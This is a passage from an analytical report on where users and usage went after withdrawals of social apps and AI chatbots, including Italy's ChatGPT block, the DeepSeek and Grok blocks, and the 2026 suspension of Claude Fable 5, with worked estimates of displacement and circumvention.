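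Aridor estimated that 82% of the minutes diverted from Instagram went to activities off the phone, 8% to TikTok and 7% to Facebook. For YouTube, the off-phone share was 93%. These figures are very uncertain, and the plausible range for Instagram's 82% is 26% to 94%. The experiment was too small to measure movement to individual apps well. For example, its estimate of zero diversion from Instagram to YouTube is compatible with anything up to 20%.

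People may also keep using a service after they stop using it on their phones. Aridor's participants could still use the blocked service on a computer, and the YouTube group watched about 9 minutes a day more there. Aridor considers this minimal, but it is nearly a fifth of the 49 minutes a day that YouTube users had been watching on their phones, and in a real block it would count as circumvention. When Aridor asked participants instead of measuring their use, the YouTube group reported watching less on other devices. Former users could make the same mistake in a survey.

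After the block ended, people who had lost an app for one week immediately returned to their old level of use. Those who had lost it for two weeks used it less than before for the remaining two weeks of the study. For Instagram, the drop was about 5 minutes a day relative to the control group, mostly among heavy users. The drop for YouTube was larger but too uncertain to rely on, although the YouTube group kept using the apps they had installed during the block.

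### What people did with the freed time

Much larger experiments had a different result on stopping. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, paid people to leave one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, while a control group left for only the first week. More than a quarter of the participants let the researchers log their phone use. Leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9, so about three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps. Leaving Instagram cut its use by 20 minutes a day and left total app use almost unchanged. The freed time went to Twitter, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps, with a few minutes going to each.

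Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, paid people to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram instead of leaving. They found that 39% of the time cut from Facebook and 29% of the time cut from Instagram went to offline activities. The researchers had worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, in an antitrust case where the company argued that it competed with a wide range of activities.

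The share of Instagram time that left the phone or went offline is 82%, 29% or roughly zero, depending on the experiment. Aridor's small student sample may explain some of the gap, as may the length of the study by Allcott and colleagues, since people have more time to find something else in six weeks than in one. None of the experiments can separate these explanations. A planner who borrows a stopping share from this literature should run the harm calculation with both a high value and a low one.

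All three experiments took an app away from some people while their friends kept it, whereas a real withdrawal removes it from everyone. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, tested whether this difference matters just before the US ban on TikTok in January 2025. They asked 900 young TikTok users how much they would have to be paid to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat for four weeks. On balance, people did not value Snapchat more when only they lost TikTok, but they did when TikTok was banned for everyone. The evidence suggests that they expected their friends to move to Snapchat with them.

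They also followed more than 800 University of Chicago students who agreed as a group to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes the students cut, they spent 8.6 more on other social apps, compared with 0.9 to 4.1 in earlier experiments on individuals. The study had no randomised control group, so something else may explain part of the difference.

This problem is probably smaller for a general assistant, which stays about as useful to a person after their friends leave. It could be serious for a role-play site that relies on characters made by other users. If those users move together, an experiment on individuals will understate how many people follow them.

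It is feasible to block chatbots for volunteers. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* required participants to install a temporary blocking tool, though it examined the effects on users rather than where they went instead. A version designed to measure where users went would have to log activity on computers as well as phones. It would still provide little information about attackers, who are unlikely to volunteer.

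### When some users keep access

Circumvention makes a measured effect smaller than the effect on people who really lost the service. In the difference-in-differences example, the block raised use of rivals by 7 minutes a week. Suppose that 30% of the blocked users kept access through a VPN and changed nothing. The other 70% must have produced the whole rise, so if e is the rise among those who lost access:

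**0.7 × e + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so e = 10**

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of how many users kept access. If 20% kept access, the corrected effect would be 8.75 minutes, and if 40% did, it would be 11.7 minutes. The correction also assumes that VPN users didn't change their habits. If they had spent 2 more minutes on rival services, perhaps because the VPN was slow, the effect on users who lost access would be about 9.1 minutes.

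Allcott and colleagues had to make a similar correction, because 15% to 20% of the people they paid to stay away still used the platform on a given day. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method that here means dividing the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the difference in how fully they stayed away. For Facebook, they divided by 0.871, which raised the effects by about 15%.

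Seven minutes is the average effect of the block as it worked in practice, so it is the right figure for judging that block. Ten minutes is a better guide to the effect of a stricter block that fewer people could evade. However, the people who evaded the first block may be the most attached to the service and may not behave like the rest.

Dilution can also distort the estimate of how many people stopped. Suppose users averaged 20 minutes a week on the chatbot before it was blocked, and 30% continued through VPNs. If use of rivals rises by 7 minutes a week, which is 35% of the original 20, then no more than 35% stopped. An analyst who sees the chatbot's recorded use in the country fall to zero might instead conclude that 65% did.

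### Signs of a wrong estimate

| Error | Likely effect on the estimate | Sign that gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Reading shares as people | Displacement appears where there was none | Rivals' shares all rise in proportion while their visits stay flat |
| A rival launch in the same week | Too much displacement to that rival | Its rise starts on the launch date, or also appears where the old service stayed open |
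| Growth of the whole market | Too much displacement to every rival | Rivals were growing just as fast before the cut-off |
| A short run-up period | Wrong in either direction | Starting the "before" period a week or two earlier changes the answer |
| Respondents recruited by the withdrawn firm | Probably too many people waiting or using the fallback | The firm's logs show that respondents used the service more than the average customer |
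| Unseen use on private machines | Too many people counted as stopping | Downloads of open-weight models jump after the cut-off |
| Circumvention | Too small an effect on rivals | VPN use jumps in the blocked country, or accounts registered there stay active from abroad |

### What to record before the cut-off

Much of this evidence is hard or impossible to collect afterwards. A provider or regulator should save the following before the cut-off date:

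- daily use of the service by country and age group, in messages or minutes as well as users, for as many months back as the records go
- the same figures for accounts that monitoring had flagged for misuse or signs of crisis, kept separate from the rest
- visits and users, not only shares, for the main rivals and the provider's own fallback, in the affected country and in several others
- the number of accounts that already connect through VPNs, and the country where each account was registered
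- a random sample of users who agree to later contact, chosen by someone outside the company, with a note of which other services they use and whether they run models at home
- a dated log of launches, price changes, outages and major news about any of these services, continued after the cut-off

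## Country blocks and app removals of AI services

Researchers have applied these methods mostly to one AI withdrawal, Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in spring 2023. ChatGPT was then four months old, and almost no competitor was open to the public. The episode is good evidence of what people do when they have no comparable service to switch to, but much weaker evidence of where they would go today.

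### How Italy's block began and ended

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order did not require OpenAI to close ChatGPT, but the company responded by blocking Italian users. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) sets out the four findings behind the decision. OpenAI did not tell people what data it collected about them, it had no proper legal basis for training on that data, and ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about them. It also had no age check, although its own terms excluded children under 13. Only the missing age check resembles the concerns behind most safety withdrawals.

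The Garante's president issued the order alone as an urgent measure, and the board ratified it on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*. Users had almost no warning, so the order suits a before-and-after study.

In *ChatGPT*, a statement of 12 April, the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain its use of data, change the legal basis for it, let people correct or delete false information, and ask Italian users their age. OpenAI could submit a plan for stronger age verification later. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI wrote to the regulator describing its changes.

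OpenAI repaired the service during the block, but the new age gate accepted whatever age the user typed in, so it probably lowered the harm rate for minors only a little. OpenAI could have added the gate while the service was running, though it might not have done so without the pressure. The Garante later fined the company €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land, the court decided the case almost entirely on a procedural point, so the ruling is little evidence of whether the block protected anybody.

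### What programmers did without ChatGPT

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, records the time of every public action. Two teams applied the difference-in-differences method to these records to compare Italian programmers with those in nearby countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, published the first results while the block was still in force. They followed about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France and tracked their releases, which are finished versions of software that others can install. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release fell by about half on the first two working days. Over the next three working days they found no significant difference. They suggested people had lost time looking for ways back in.

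That result was fragile, because only about 2.4% of these programmers published a release on a given day, the other measures of output did not change detectably, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced an earlier study by the same researchers, followed more than 36,000 programmers for four working days before and after Italy's ChatGPT block and added Spain to the comparison group. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, except that Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. Less experienced programmers, those with accounts opened in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that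 faulty answers from ChatGPT had been slowing novices down, but they can't rule out that the chatbot was a distraction.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT until four weeks after it. Output, measured by the number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes to projects, fell by 6.4% during the block and then returned to its earlier level. Among the quarter of programmers who had joined GitHub most recently, output fell by 15.2%, and there is weak evidence that it had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back.

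Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short period the earlier study covered. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week alone. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and measured output differently, and it isn't clear which of these choices matters most.

Programmers' output is only indirect evidence of where use went. If it holds steady, they may have regained access, found another tool, or never relied much on ChatGPT. A fall suggests that some people lost something they could not fully replace, but it does not show how many stopped using AI.

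### Circumvention during the block

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were getting round the block. Using a version of synthetic control with other EU countries as the comparison, they found that on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than they would otherwise have been, on a 100-point scale of relative interest. The rise averaged about 21 points over the week and faded within days.

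The researchers took the drop in searches as a sign that people had found a way back in, but searches would also drop if people had given up. A search index doesn't show how many people were involved, and the researchers could not get daily figures for VPN use.

Their other measure is the use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are connecting from. Some people reach it through unlisted entry points called bridges. The number of Italians using Tor bridges rose by roughly 9% and stayed higher all week, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. This suggests that some people did more than search, but without a starting number we can't tell whether they were a few hundred or many thousands. The Tor figures also don't record which sites people visited, so only the timing links the rise to ChatGPT.

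The estimates include users who kept access, and nobody can correct for this without knowing their share. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by repeating their analysis on the first week only, assuming that few people would have set up a VPN so soon, and got similar results. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which casts doubt on that assumption. The true effect on programmers who lost ChatGPT was probably larger than either study's average. Many employers forbid VPNs on work devices, so circumvention may have been more common at home than at work.

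### Why the studies found so little switching

The two teams disagree about what else Italians could have used. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues give a more convincing account, with dates for the main alternatives. Bard opened in Europe on 13 July 2023, Meta released Llama five days later, and Claude did not launch in Europe until May 2024. If those dates are right, Italians who lost ChatGPT in April 2023 could not simply have moved to one of these rivals. Getting around the block was the main way to carry on, and it is the only response for which the studies found any direct sign.

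GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, remained available throughout the block. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether programmers switched to it by comparing projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. If many people had switched, the block should have done less damage in the supported languages. Output fell by 5.2% in those languages and by 8.5% in the rest, a gap consistent with switching but well within the margin of error. The number of new languages people took up showed the opposite pattern.

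The researchers concluded that there was no substantial move to Copilot, though their test could have missed a small one. The test is also weak evidence about switching between chatbots, because Copilot cost money and at the time only completed code, whereas ChatGPT was free and answered questions.

Both studies cover people who write public code. They have no data on students, office workers or people who used ChatGPT for company, and neither measured ChatGPT use directly.

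### What changes when rivals are plentiful

Italian users had almost no choice of chatbot in April 2023 but many to choose from two years later. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) tracked visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot services in 135 countries. Monthly visits rose from about 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025.

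With so many free alternatives now available, a block should lead fewer users to evade it and more to switch to a rival, which takes less effort. People with a strong reason to want one particular service are the likely exceptions. Fewer people would probably stop using chatbots altogether, because chatbots are part of more people's routines than in early 2023. These are inferences from changes in the market, as no study has yet repeated the Italian analysis for a block in a country with many rival services.

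Within two months of the January 2025 release of R1, a model from the Chinese chatbot service DeepSeek, visits to Chinese chatbot sites had risen by 460%, and their share of all visits had grown from 3% to 13%. Visits to American sites and to other Chinese sites kept growing steadily, so many people seem to have tried DeepSeek without leaving the service they already used. If they lost DeepSeek, they would probably fall back on that service, though traffic totals cannot confirm this.

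### DeepSeek's removal from app stores

Italy and South Korea both acted against DeepSeek within weeks of its rise, and in both cases the concern was personal data.

The Garante ordered DeepSeek to block its chatbot in Italy in January 2025, as Benzinga reported. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but there seem to be no public figures on how many Italians used the service before or after.

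The South Korean case is better documented. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that DeepSeek had collected too much personal information and sent user data to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. It recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while it fixed these problems, and DeepSeek agreed, according to Fortune (2025). The Apple and Google stores stopped offering the app at 6 p.m. on 15 February, but people who had already installed it could keep using it, and anyone could still use the service on a computer, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. An official said that DeepSeek had no suitable way of cutting off installed copies. The commission advised people not to type personal information into the app and to delete it if necessary.

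Downloads resumed on 28 April, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and accepted some of the commission's recommendations, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported.

Existing users lost only the ability to reinstall the app, so by a strict definition the South Korean measure was hardly a withdrawal. Its effect on them depended on whether they followed the advice, and there are no figures on that. The commission had no estimate of the number of users. The best available figure, from the analysis firm Wiseapp Retail and reported by PBS, is that DeepSeek had about 1.2 million smartphone users in the fourth week of January, second only to ChatGPT. That was three weeks before the removal, and no comparable figure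 for the following ten weeks seems to be public.

A simple before-and-after comparison of DeepSeek's use in South Korea would mislead, because DeepSeek was losing ground elsewhere too. By August 2025 American services had about 93% of the visits that Wang and Siler-Evans counted, and the Chinese share had fallen to around half its peak. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's usage rate dropped from 7.2% early in the year to about 3% by July, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*. An analyst would have to subtract this wider decline before attributing any of the decline in South Korea to the app's removal.

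After DeepSeek's app is removed, people can still run its open-weight models at home or use them through another company's service. Wang and Siler-Evans point out that web-traffic data miss models that people run on their own computers, so their figures probably understate the use of Chinese models.

Running the model at home sends no conversations to DeepSeek or ByteDance, so switching to it would have reduced the risk that worried the South Korean regulator, but it would also have left users with fewer safeguards against misuse.

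### The blocks of Grok

Malaysia and Indonesia both temporarily blocked Grok over sexual deepfakes. No usage figures for Grok or its rivals in either country seem to be public, so the share of Grok users who switched to each rival is unknown.

These blocks differ from the earlier ones because the harm fell mainly on people who were not using the service. Someone who makes deepfakes has a reason to look for another image tool, while someone who asks Grok about the news can turn to any chatbot, so the average user's destination would be a poor guide to where deepfake makers go. A country's block also can't stop people elsewhere from making images of its citizens. Grok is built into the social network X and also has its own site and app, so an evaluator would need to establish which of these each order closed.

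Monthly traffic data like those in the RAND study would probably be too coarse to detect displacement from a block as short as Malaysia's. If Grok had 3% of a country's chatbot visits, the block lasted 13 days of a 31-day month, and every lost visit went to a rival, the rivals' total for the month would rise by about 1.3%. Visits to the sites in the RAND study grew by an average of about 8% a month between April 2024 and August 2025 without any block. Daily figures would make the effect easier to see, especially for a small rival that received most of the displaced use.

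### Three effects that can look alike

After a block or removal, news reports often mention a fall in downloads or a jump in a competitor's ranking. These figures can reflect fewer people joining the service, existing users using it less, or displacement, in which existing users move elsewhere.

| Case | Joining the service | Use by existing users | Movement to other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Blocked, apart from circumvention | No direct count; studies of programmers' output disagree | No sign of a large move to Copilot |
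| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | App gone from the stores; no known count | No known count | No known count |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | App downloads stopped; website still open | Still possible; no known count after January | No known count |
| Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia, 2026 | Blocked for a time; no known count | No known count | No known count |

Download counts are particularly easy to misread. In China, where DeepSeek faced no removal, its downloads fell by 72% in the second quarter of 2025 while its users fell by only 9%, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek chatbot loses ground in China* (2025). The download figures alone would have suggested a collapse in use. In South Korea, the app's removal from the two app stores necessarily cut downloads there to zero, so that figure would confirm only the removal.

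A fall in total users can be just as misleading, because every service loses some users each week and gains new ones. Suppose that 3% of DeepSeek's 1.2 million South Korean smartphone users normally left each week and the same number joined. If the app's removal stopped new users from joining, about 885,000 would be left after ten weeks. The total would have fallen by 26%, although the removal had not made anyone leave.

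In this example, 36,000 people a week would have installed DeepSeek but could not. Some of them would have used another chatbot instead, raising its traffic. Counting them as displaced users would inflate the diversion ratio to that chatbot, because they were not already using DeepSeek.

The formula for the change in harm covers only existing users, so an app-store removal needs a second calculation for people who would otherwise have joined. For each of them, the change in harm is the rate of harm at the service they use instead, or zero if they use none, minus the rate they would have had at the removed service. If a removal mainly affects newcomers, as South Korea's did, most of its benefit or damage may come from them. For existing users, the effect depends on whether any of them stopped using the app even though it still worked.

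## The nineteen-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

South Korea's app removal mostly affected people who had not yet joined DeepSeek, but Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 cut off every existing user of the model on the same evening. Nearly all of them could still use an older Claude model. There is also better evidence of where use moved after the suspension than after the country blocks, because many programmers publish their work and OpenRouter publishes its traffic data.

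### From launch to return

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives the government's order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | All customers lose both models |
| 13 June | The Chinese company Zhipu AI opens GLM-5.2 to its coding subscribers |
| 15 June | Anthropic and the Commerce Department hold talks and don't agree |
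| 16–17 June | GLM-5.2 reaches OpenRouter, and Zhipu publishes its weights |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier and limits on use |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has heavy safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The order covered both. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, it required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

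Anthropic took a little over four and a half hours to comply. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the last reply came just before 10 p.m. The next attempt returned an error rather than a reply from another Claude model. Apps that requested Fable 5 by name presumably failed in the same way until their developers chose a replacement, so their users had no say in which model they got. The cut-off came on a Friday night, so Monday 15 June was the first working day without the model.

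Anthropic met Commerce Department officials that Monday. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reported that the department was willing to restore Fable 5 if Anthropic dealt with the weakness that concerned it, but the two sides could not agree on whether the concern was valid. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but made no similar exemption for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, though only for US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

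Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return to the large cloud platforms later.

Fable 5 returned with stricter safeguards and tighter usage limits than before the suspension. Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Until 7 July, subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and under the announced terms they would then have to buy credits to use it. These restrictions affect how to interpret any count of returning users.

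### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The letter gave Anthropic no details. Mayer Brown found that the letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about products that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

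The government had reasons for concern beyond this one report. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. The company also thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, meaning a method that gets past the filters for a whole class of dangerous tasks. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

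Anthropic mainly objected that the response was disproportionate. It said that the bypass had produced only minor or harmless results, and that nobody had shown it a result that led to harm. It argued that if every narrow weakness justified a recall, almost no company could release a new frontier model. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and transparent rules.

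The lawyers questioned whether the Commerce Department had the authority to issue the order. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and its published advice since 2009 had been that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The two sides disagreed about h₀, the harm rate of the withdrawn model in the harm calculation. If a bypassed Fable 5 offered an attacker nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 already did, h₀ was close to the harm rates of the services users moved to. The suspension could then reduce harm only by making some people stop instead of switching, and anyone who moved to a service with weaker safeguards would have increased harm. If the bypass instead gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, no other public model was as dangerous,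 and the suspension would have reduced harm even if every user had switched.

Anthropic's published tests favour the first view. Anthropic also says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic is an interested party, and outsiders can't check the government's side because the letter gave no evidence.

Anthropic could probably have built the new classifier while the model was running, since it says it updates its classifiers as it learns of new techniques. It is harder to judge whether it would have moved as fast without the pressure.

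### What users could still reach

Opus 4.8 was the obvious fallback. It had come out on 28 May and was Anthropic's best public model until Fable 5 appeared twelve days later. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compares the two on SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from real software problems. Opus 4.8 solved 69.2% of the tasks and Fable 5 solved 80.0%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks, the gap was only 1.6 points. One reason is that Fable 5's safety filters were already passing one run in five to Opus 4.8.

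The rival model GPT-5.5 remained open to everyone. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post about the suspension, OpenAI restricted the launch of its successor, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. As a result, most displaced users could not move to OpenAI's newest model.

GLM-5.2 launched so close to the suspension that it complicates any measurement of displacement. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) dates the launch to the day after the cut-off. On 14 June the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) reported that Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, had opened the model to all subscribers of its coding service and would offer it to other developers, with open weights, the following week. Zhipu had begun testing GLM-5.2 with some subscribers about two days earlier, so the launch was close regardless of the suspension.

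For ordinary coding, GLM-5.2 was nearly as good as the fallback, Opus 4.8. Zhao Ying, writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that it scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, against 75.1 for Opus 4.8 and 72.6 for GPT-5.5. On SWE-Marathon, the hardest test Zhao reports, it scored 13 against Opus 4.8's 26. It cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5, and its licence lets anyone run and change it. CAISI's mixed results suggest that its safeguards did not compare as well.

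Shen found that the suspension led developers and businesses around the world to reconsider their dependence on American models. An analyst Shen interviewed pointed to the rally in Zhipu's shares, but that is evidence of investors' expectations rather than users' behavior.

### What programmers did

Hua had no unaffected country to use as a comparison, so the study used unaffected people instead. It relies on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that someone accepts ("merges") or rejects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add a line to a pull request crediting the model used.

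The treated group was 297 developers who opened at least one public pull request naming Fable 5 during the three days it was available. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who named Opus 4.8 between late May and mid-July and never named Fable 5. Before the launch, the two groups looked similar in how many pull requests they opened and how many succeeded.

This is how the treated developers' work changed:

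| | 26 May–9 June | 9–12 June | 15–30 June | 2–15 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Not yet released | Available | Suspended | Available again |
| Pull requests with a Claude credit line | 6.7% | 16.5% | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Share of those naming Fable 5 | – | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |
| All pull requests merged within seven days | 92.7% | 94.6% | 91.8% | 90.5% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of the pull requests with a Claude credit line named Opus 4.8. This is not a diversion ratio to the fallback, because developers who moved to GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2 would no longer produce the credit line and would drop out of the count. Of the 253 treated developers who opened pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened any with a Claude credit. Pull requests that named Opus 4.8 made up about 5% of all the pull requests from treated developers.

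The other 93% carry no Claude credit line, and Hua cannot tell which tool, if any, wrote them. Many could still be Claude's work, because developers rarely leave the model's name in the description. In a sample of merged pull requests whose underlying code credited a Claude model, only 1% also named the model in the description.

Credit lines fell from 16.5% to 6.7%, exactly where they stood before Fable 5 came out. A simpler explanation than people leaving Claude is that a burst of enthusiasm for a new model ended and users went back to what they had been doing the week before its release.

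Hua mainly asked whether losing the better model hurt the developers' work. Using difference-in-differences, Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 4.3. Among many alternative versions of the analysis, only one gave a statistically significant gain, of 3.6 points. The developers did not slow down either, opening an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it.

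That makes it unlikely that many of them stopped coding or lost much time. When Italians lost ChatGPT and had almost nothing to replace it, Bonabi and colleagues measured a 6.4% fall in programmers' output. Fable 5 users could switch to a good fallback, Opus 4.8, by changing one setting, and Hua suggests that Opus 4.8 could already do most of the tasks people give to coding tools.

A merge is a weak measure of quality, though. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. The merge rate was also already above 90%, which left little room for a better model to raise it. If Fable 5's advantage lay in fewer hidden mistakes, this study would probably have missed it.

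After the return, the share naming Fable 5 recovered to only 26.9%. One developer's custom credit line, which names no model, accounts for about 28% of the group's Claude pull requests in July. Without that developer, the share would be roughly 37%, still less than half its level at launch. The usage cap, the stricter classifier, the 4 July holiday, Anthropic's release of Sonnet 5 on 30 June and fading novelty could all have limited the recovery. The figures don't distinguish people who had settled on Opus 4.8 from people who would have returned to it anyway.

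The order was not aimed at programmers who publish their code and credit their AI tool, so their behavior is poor evidence about foreign intelligence services or anyone who wanted Fable 5 for an attack.

### Reading the OpenRouter traffic

Hua could not see usage of rival companies' models, but OpenRouter's data includes it. *Quantitative Analysis* used OpenRouter's daily figures for June to calculate each company's share of prompt tokens, the text that users and their programs send to a model. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of 9–15 June to 17.6% in the week of 23–29 June, while the share of Zhipu's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost.

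The zero is wrong, because the post's daily table shows an older model, GLM-5.1, processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or about 1.8% of all traffic in the week of 2–8 June. The later percentages match GLM-5.2's traffic alone, so the weekly table seems to leave out GLM-5.1. It probably leaves out other small models too, because eight companies' shares add up to almost exactly 100% in the first two weeks.

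Converting shares into tokens, and taking both GLM models from the daily table, gives a different picture:

| Company | 9–15 June (trillion tokens) | 23–29 June (trillion tokens) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (GLM) | 0.4 | 2.3 | +1.9 |
| Xiaomi | 4.1 | 4.8 | +0.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.8 | 1.4 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek | 7.0 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Google | 2.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Anthropic | 5.9 | 5.6 | −0.3 |
| Tencent | 3.8 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
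| MiniMax | 4.5 | 3.6 | −0.9 |

GLM gained about 1.9 trillion weekly tokens, or about 1.7 trillion if the post's 6.7% is the right end point. Anthropic lost 0.32 trillion. Because total traffic grew, Anthropic would have needed about a trillion more than it ended with to keep its share. Even if all of Anthropic's lost traffic had gone to GLM, it would explain between a sixth and three-fifths of GLM's gain, depending on how the loss is measured.

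The lower part of that range seems more likely. The first of the two weeks included the excitement of Fable 5's launch, which inflated Anthropic's starting figure. Measured from the week before the launch, Anthropic's tokens rose from 4.6 to 5.6 trillion, about 0.5 trillion fewer than if its share had stayed constant. That shortfall is a quarter of GLM's gain. MiniMax and Tencent, whose models were not suspended, together lost four times as many tokens as Anthropic did, so some of GLM's new traffic may well have come from them.

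The timing of GLM-5.1's rise also points to the launch of GLM-5.2. Displaced Fable 5 users looking for a Chinese substitute could have used GLM-5.1 on Monday 15 June, the first working day of the suspension, but it processed 50 billion tokens that day, fewer than on an average day before the suspension. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday, the day GLM-5.2 appeared on OpenRouter, and to 345 billion on Wednesday, then fell as GLM-5.2 took over. The post doesn't establish whether coding tools sent requests to the older model automatically or developers were trying both. Either way, the rise began on a rival's release date, which is one sign that a before-and-after comparison overstates displacement. Displaced users who were waiting for GLM-5.2 would produce the same pattern, so the timing doesn't rule displacement out.

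Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. According to the post, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task that took GPT-5.5 16,000, so someone who moved the same work from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would use more than two and a half times as many tokens. By June most of OpenRouter's tokens came from software agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish one job. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) calculates that by October the average agent's request was about 24 times as long as a person's. A few accounts running agents can therefore shift a company's weekly total.

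OpenRouter is only one gateway, and its *AI Model Rankings* (2026) warns that the figures don't cover the whole market or the use of companies' own services. They leave out people who lost Fable 5 in Claude's app and switched to Opus 4.8 there, and subscribers to Zhipu's coding service. OpenRouter's customers can change models very easily, so they probably switch more than most users.

Finally, Fable 5 was three days old when it was suspended. Few companies had built it into anything, and the post cites the research firm Forrester's view that this would limit Anthropic's direct losses. Tunguz, an investor, reports figures from the expense-management company Ramp in which Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens a month after launch. If its share of Anthropic's OpenRouter traffic in June was similar, Fable 5 handled about 0.36 trillion tokens a week there, less than a fifth of what GLM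 gained. The post's weekly and daily tables do not list Fable 5's tokens separately, and without those figures no one can calculate a diversion ratio to GLM or to anything else.

Hua knows of no other AI model that disappeared for all its customers in this way. Users could respond quite differently to the suspension of a model that had been in use for a year, since more software would depend on it and more people would have something to lose by waiting.

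### Whether the change lasted

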